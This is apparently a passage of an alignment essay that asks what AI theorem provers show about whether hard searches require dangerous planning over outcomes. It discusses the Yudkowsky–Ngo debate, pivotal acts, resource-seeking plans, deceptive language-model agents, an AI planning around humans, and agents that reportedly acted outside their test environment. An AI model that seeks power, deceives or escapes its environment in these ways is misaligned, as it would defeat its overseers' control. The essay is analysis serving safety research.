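Taking direction from a mathematician is harder, since requests are usually incomplete. If someone asks for a proof that "the sequence grows quickly", the agent has to work out what they would count as quick. Formal statements can also fail to capture what people mean. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements expressed what they were meant to. On Prove2Me, humans therefore check the main goal, its definitions and the milestone lemmas, while the agents may add other lemmas freely. The agents then have to guess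 less about what people mean.

Writing for a reader depends most on modeling another mind, because the writer must judge what the reader already knows and where they will get lost. The Riemann hypothesis proof shows that this skill is separate from proving, since Lean accepted 17 million lines but Alpöge called the machine-written draft for humans unreadable.

### What would count as evidence

Success at influencing others is weak evidence that a system models them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Dharna and colleagues describe a learning method called LOLA, which explicitly models how its opponent learns and discovered tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then betray only after a betrayal). A later method, M-FOS, discovered a strategy for extorting its opponent without an explicit model of it.

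Skill at lying isn't conclusive evidence of a good general model of other minds either. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the hidden-traitor game Among Us, cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. A good general model of other minds should help with both, although detection may be the harder task.

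A better test would change what one agent believes and leave everything else the same. Suppose three agents share a proof, and the first discovers that lemma 4 is false. In one version it tells both of the others, and in the other version it tells only the second agent. We ask the second agent which lemma the third will try next. If its answer depends on whether the third got the message, it is tracking the third agent's beliefs. The proof state is identical in both versions, so a system that represents only the proof state must give the same answer in both. Cicero was designed to make this distinction, since it based its prediction for each player on the conversation it had shared with that player.

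An agent could pass this test and still not use the ability when it proves theorems. To check, one could give it the same theorem twice, mentioning in one case that a referee who dislikes long calculations will read the Lean file. Better comments would show only that the agent writes with a reader in mind. If it chose a different proof, even though Lean would have accepted either, a prediction about the referee probably influenced the proof search itself.

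## What provers show about the claim that capable thinking requires planning over outcomes

In September 2021, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He added that if proving theorems were enough to save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

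Yudkowsky argued that hard tasks need a powerful search for plans that work, and that the danger lies in that search, no matter who carries out the plan. But he already thought theorem proving might be an exception, which is relevant when people cite theorem provers against him.

### The claim in the 2021 debate

Yudkowsky expected that soon after somebody built an AI capable of destroying the world, many others would be able to build one too. He thought somebody would therefore have to use an early system to stop the others, and he called this a *pivotal act*. His usual example, which he didn't recommend, was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt the chips AI runs on. Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought this might be less dangerous because the AI would be solving intellectual problems, not achieving outcomes in the world.

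Yudkowsky doubted that the distinction would help. He described the problems he had in mind as searches for an input whose result gets a high score:

```text
find an input x for which  score( result(x) )  is high
```

For a plan, x is a series of actions and result(x) is what happens in the world. For a proof, x is a text, result(x) is the result of Lean's check, and the score is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if not. Yudkowsky deliberately kept the description abstract, hoping that people would recognise the structure in more places, and proof search clearly has that structure.

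Yudkowsky also expected skills to carry over between tasks with this structure. The first AI that training produces that drives red cars well will probably drive blue ones too, though in principle someone could build one that can't. Evolution selected humans for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same abilities later produced nuclear power. He suspected that mathematicians reuse these older abilities when they prove theorems, so skill at proving might carry over to manipulating people.

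On this view, it makes little difference who executes a plan. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, the result is the same whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paper clips. It would be at least as dangerous as an AI with that aim, because the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do".

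Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, compared a plan that works to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and past mirrors. Such a plan needs ways to correct for obstacles, and these would also tend to work against people who try to stop or redirect it.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about theorem proving. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a disputed problem in number theory. He suggested that one could then try to build a shallow mind that had memorised a huge number of proof patterns through self-play and searched very deeply. It would need something like AlphaZero's search to direct it, since human mathematics is full of goals and subgoals. But that search might not need to reflect on itself, so it could be much easier to build a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but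 not agentic".

AlphaProof, which came three years later, matches this description well, except that it wasn't superhuman.

### The dilemma

Provers still pose a dilemma for anyone who holds the claim without this exception. If proof search counts as planning, AlphaProof shows that powerful planning can be harmless. If it doesn't count, then high capability doesn't require planning, because AlphaProof can solve problems that are too hard for nearly all humans.

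The example of a harmless planner refutes the view that any sufficiently strong search is dangerous. Yudkowsky came close to this view when he told Ngo that in some sense "it is the search itself that is dangerous" when it is strong enough. His claim that difficult thinking involves planning over outcomes was about the systems that people would probably build first with current methods. When Ngo summarised him as saying what an AI "will need" to do, he objected that hardly anything is necessary for every possible design. The example of capability without planning therefore refutes a broader view that he didn't hold, that all difficult thinking is planning over outcomes.

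A defender can answer both arguments by saying that the claim is about tasks entangled with the world, such as curing cancer, and that proving theorems isn't one of them. I think this reply is fair, but the defender still needs to explain why entanglement makes a hard search dangerous, and how much entanglement is enough to do so.

### Why a hard search might be dangerous

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) paraphrases a conversation between Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Arnold first suggests that the danger comes from goals that an AI develops during training. Wentworth asks him to imagine instead a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.

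Nobody has chosen or carried out any of these plans, but most of the ones that might work involve acquiring resources. Most ways of doing that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. An honest AI that only prints plans from the top of the list would therefore print mostly harmful ones. Wentworth says the problem lies in the "actual raw difficulty of the search", not in the AI that decides and acts, where people look for it.

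Wentworth's argument depends on two facts about such plans: few of them work, and most of those that work do harm. Only the first is true of proofs. Nearly every text fails as a proof of a given theorem, but the ones that succeed, except those that exploit a bug in the checker, differ mainly in length and clarity. However hard a proof search becomes, it won't have to reject many harmful successes to find a harmless one, so difficulty alone is not enough to create the danger he describes.

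Checking is also much cheaper in Lean. In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt doubted that it mattered much whether 1% of plans are good or only 0.00000001%. He measured the difference in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out a good plan:

```text
1 good plan in 100               log₂(100)   ≈   7 bits
1 good plan in 10,000,000,000    log₂(10¹⁰)  ≈  33 bits
```

He thought that existing methods of training AI on human judgements could supply 33 bits. Oliver Habryka replied that evaluating 100 million plans at ten hours each would take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt answered that people can also compare bad plans, and training can then move towards the better ones.

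Habryka's objection mostly doesn't apply to proofs. If Lean needs one second per proof, a thousand computers can check 100 million proofs in a little over a day, and failed proofs do no damage. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics to this kind of automatic checking. If that is right, the success of provers is weak evidence about tasks where each check needs hours of human judgement.

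### Where to draw the line

Ngo responded to Raemon's post by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster;
- write a Shakespeare-level poem;
- solve the Riemann hypothesis;
- found a billion-dollar company;
- cure cancer;
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company;
- take over the USA;
- solve the alignment problem;
- take over the galaxy.

He thought the argument clearly fails for chess and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in each case, so some further reason is needed to put curing cancer on the dangerous side. Humans need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but they are also badly suited to many kinds of abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. Systems less agentic than humans might beat them at cancer research too.

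The commenter DaemonicSigil guessed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and entanglement, and not at half, twice or ten times that level.

DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold, but suggested that a special-purpose program might build a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. If the company has to sell a real product in a competitive industry, however, the program has to outwit its competitors, and it is then close to realising that it could outwit humans in general. This example is more useful than a single scale of entanglement because it identifies an ability, outwitting others, that some tasks require and a closed prover's task does not.

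Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that a chess program does what we want because its programmers can fully describe the space it searches and needn't give it any other options. A person told to win at chess, he says, would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of learning the game. He expects a powerful general AI to look for indirect methods too, including acquiring resources, whether it is told to win at chess or work on the Riemann hypothesis. The same task can therefore be safe for a system limited to a formal search space and unsafe for a general one.

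Garrett Baker added that the system must be unable to infer that a larger world exists outside its environment. NanoProof meets both conditions. The basic AlphaProof Nexus agent has a tightly restricted set of actions, but it doesn't meet Baker's condition because the Gemini model it uses contains information about the larger world.

Ngo agreed with Mowshowitz about powerful general agents. But he argued that such an agent would do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behaviour reveals little about how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task will be. More agentic systems may do the task better, he argued, even if agency isn't necessary to do it very well.

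I find Soares's way of drawing the line the most helpful. Reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. A plan of usable length has to include an instruction like "study the result and choose the next experiment", so its safety depends on the reasoner that follows that instruction.

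A Lean proof doesn't need such a reasoner. It can cover infinitely many numbers in a few lines, and once Lean accepts it, nobody has to make further decisions for the theorem to hold. Soares agreed with another commenter that some plans can also be shortened without including a full reasoner, so the difference is one of degree. A task becomes more dangerous the more its plan has to leave to later reasoning, which partly answers Ngo's question.

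### Plans that only humans execute

Shah summarised Ngo's alternatives in November 2021, and two of them resemble closed provers. One is a general AI that states plans for a goal but doesn't execute them, much as a closed prover prints a proof without acting on it. The other makes effective plans towards ends that are properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a human user, rather than real-world outcomes. A closed prover's search also aims only at a property of the proof, which is that Lean accepts it.

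Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement in having humans carry out an AI's plans, if those plans were powerful enough to save the world. An AI whose plans were too weak to have large consequences would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock". He had told Ngo much the same about an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Such an AI might be somewhat safer, but anyone could enter the actual situation as the hypothetical one, and the same AI would then produce dangerous plans. The tower of blocks is a small example of this, because a prover can return a plan for real blocks without any change to its search.

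According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky held that systems pursuing ends other than outcomes are possible but difficult to build. He thought these ends tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans work, and that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably won't be designed that way.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning. But he thought measures like leaving execution to humans raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, because the AI would have to devise a plan too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Yudkowsky's reply shows that human execution doesn't guarantee safety, which is compatible with Shah's view that it helps up to a point.

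Provers don't show where that point is. People can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading its 17 million lines, because Lean has checked that it is valid, which is all they need from it. No existing checker could determine what would happen if people followed an AI's plan of that length for building nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky warned Shah about a related mistake. People imagine a helpful AI providing recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it would be. Anyone who cites AlphaProof as evidence that an AI could safely design nanotechnology makes this mistake.

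### What closed provers establish

AlphaProof and NanoProof show that a system can be good at hard mathematics (Olympiad problems, in AlphaProof's case) without a model of people or the physical world. Ngo expected that an AI could go further and become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky also thought this plausible, so the result does little to decide between them.

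Ngo later complained that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism was precise enough to make predictions. He asked for impressive advance predictions, which would help him distinguish a clear concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that some ideas are more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity, and that we shouldn't expect such ideas to predict a new planet. If so, the success of a closed prover can't be strong evidence for or against his idea.

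Yudkowsky predicted that the ability to take over the world would emerge relatively slowly from training on theorem proving, especially if a network only recognised patterns and a separate program did the searching. AlphaProof has roughly this design. Its record is consistent with his prediction but doesn't test what would happen at much higher levels of skill.

The evidence about research mathematics is more mixed. The basic Nexus agent solved nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof could not. Those problems may have required broad knowledge, which would fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that mathematicians draw on general reasoning, but Gemini may also have been the stronger model.

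None of this settles whether a closed prover would acquire goals beyond its proofs.

### What agentic provers establish

In the summer of 2026, people still disagreed about how capable AI mathematicians were. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) said AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. It listed Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among results that show what current AI can and can't do. By November, Alpöge and Claude had completed the third task on Ngo's list.

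Alpöge steered that project, and OpenAI's staff directed the work on Navier–Stokes, so neither project shows what the models could have done alone. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a paper in arithmetic geometry that its system Aletheia produced without human intervention. That result is much smaller, but it shows that people don't always have to supply the direction.

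These systems are capable enough for the dilemma, but they don't fit either side of it. They can't show that capability doesn't require planning over outcomes unless we know that they don't plan this way, and a general agent with tools might. An agent proving a theorem without hurting anyone also isn't enough to show that powerful planning can be harmless. The same agent might behave differently on another task, and in July other AI agents acted outside their test environment.

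The first AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis was a general language model working with a mathematician, not a narrow prover. This partly answers Ngo's question, but we still don't know whether a less agentic system could have done it.

The models that prove the hardest theorems can also write software and discuss politics. This doesn't necessarily support Yudkowsky's comparison with cars, because the models learned about the world from ordinary text as well as from mathematics. Their other abilities may not have come from proving theorems.

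Some companies are interested in mathematics partly because they hope it will help produce general intelligence, according to Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said the key is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. If the companies are right, progress on provers could also make AI systems better at tasks that involve the outside world.

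Yudkowsky gave Shah a scenario in which an AI's planning spreads from games to people. The AI learns to plan in video games, solves puzzles, controls robots and reads an enormous amount of text. It realizes that humans produce the text and starts to plan around them much as it planned around the Goombas, the simple enemies in *Super Mario Bros*. AlphaProof's training was far too narrow for this. The language model in an agentic prover has had much broader training, although that doesn't show that the scenario will happen.

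MIRI's 2025 introduction, *The Problem*, is likewise about AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to dealing with people. Proofs about numbers and fluids provide no evidence on whether anyone needs to perform a pivotal act or whether most plans that would cure cancer are harmful.

Provers could show whether skill at proving carries over to planning in the world, but only with a suitable comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a general language model intensively on Lean proofs and give another copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as translation. Both would then run a simulated company with rivals, suppliers and an owner who sometimes changes the instructions. If the copy trained on proofs did clearly better at outwitting its rivals, that would support Yudkowsky's expectation. If it improved only at mathematics, that would support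 Ngo's hope that an AI can be much better at intellectual work than at gaining power over people.
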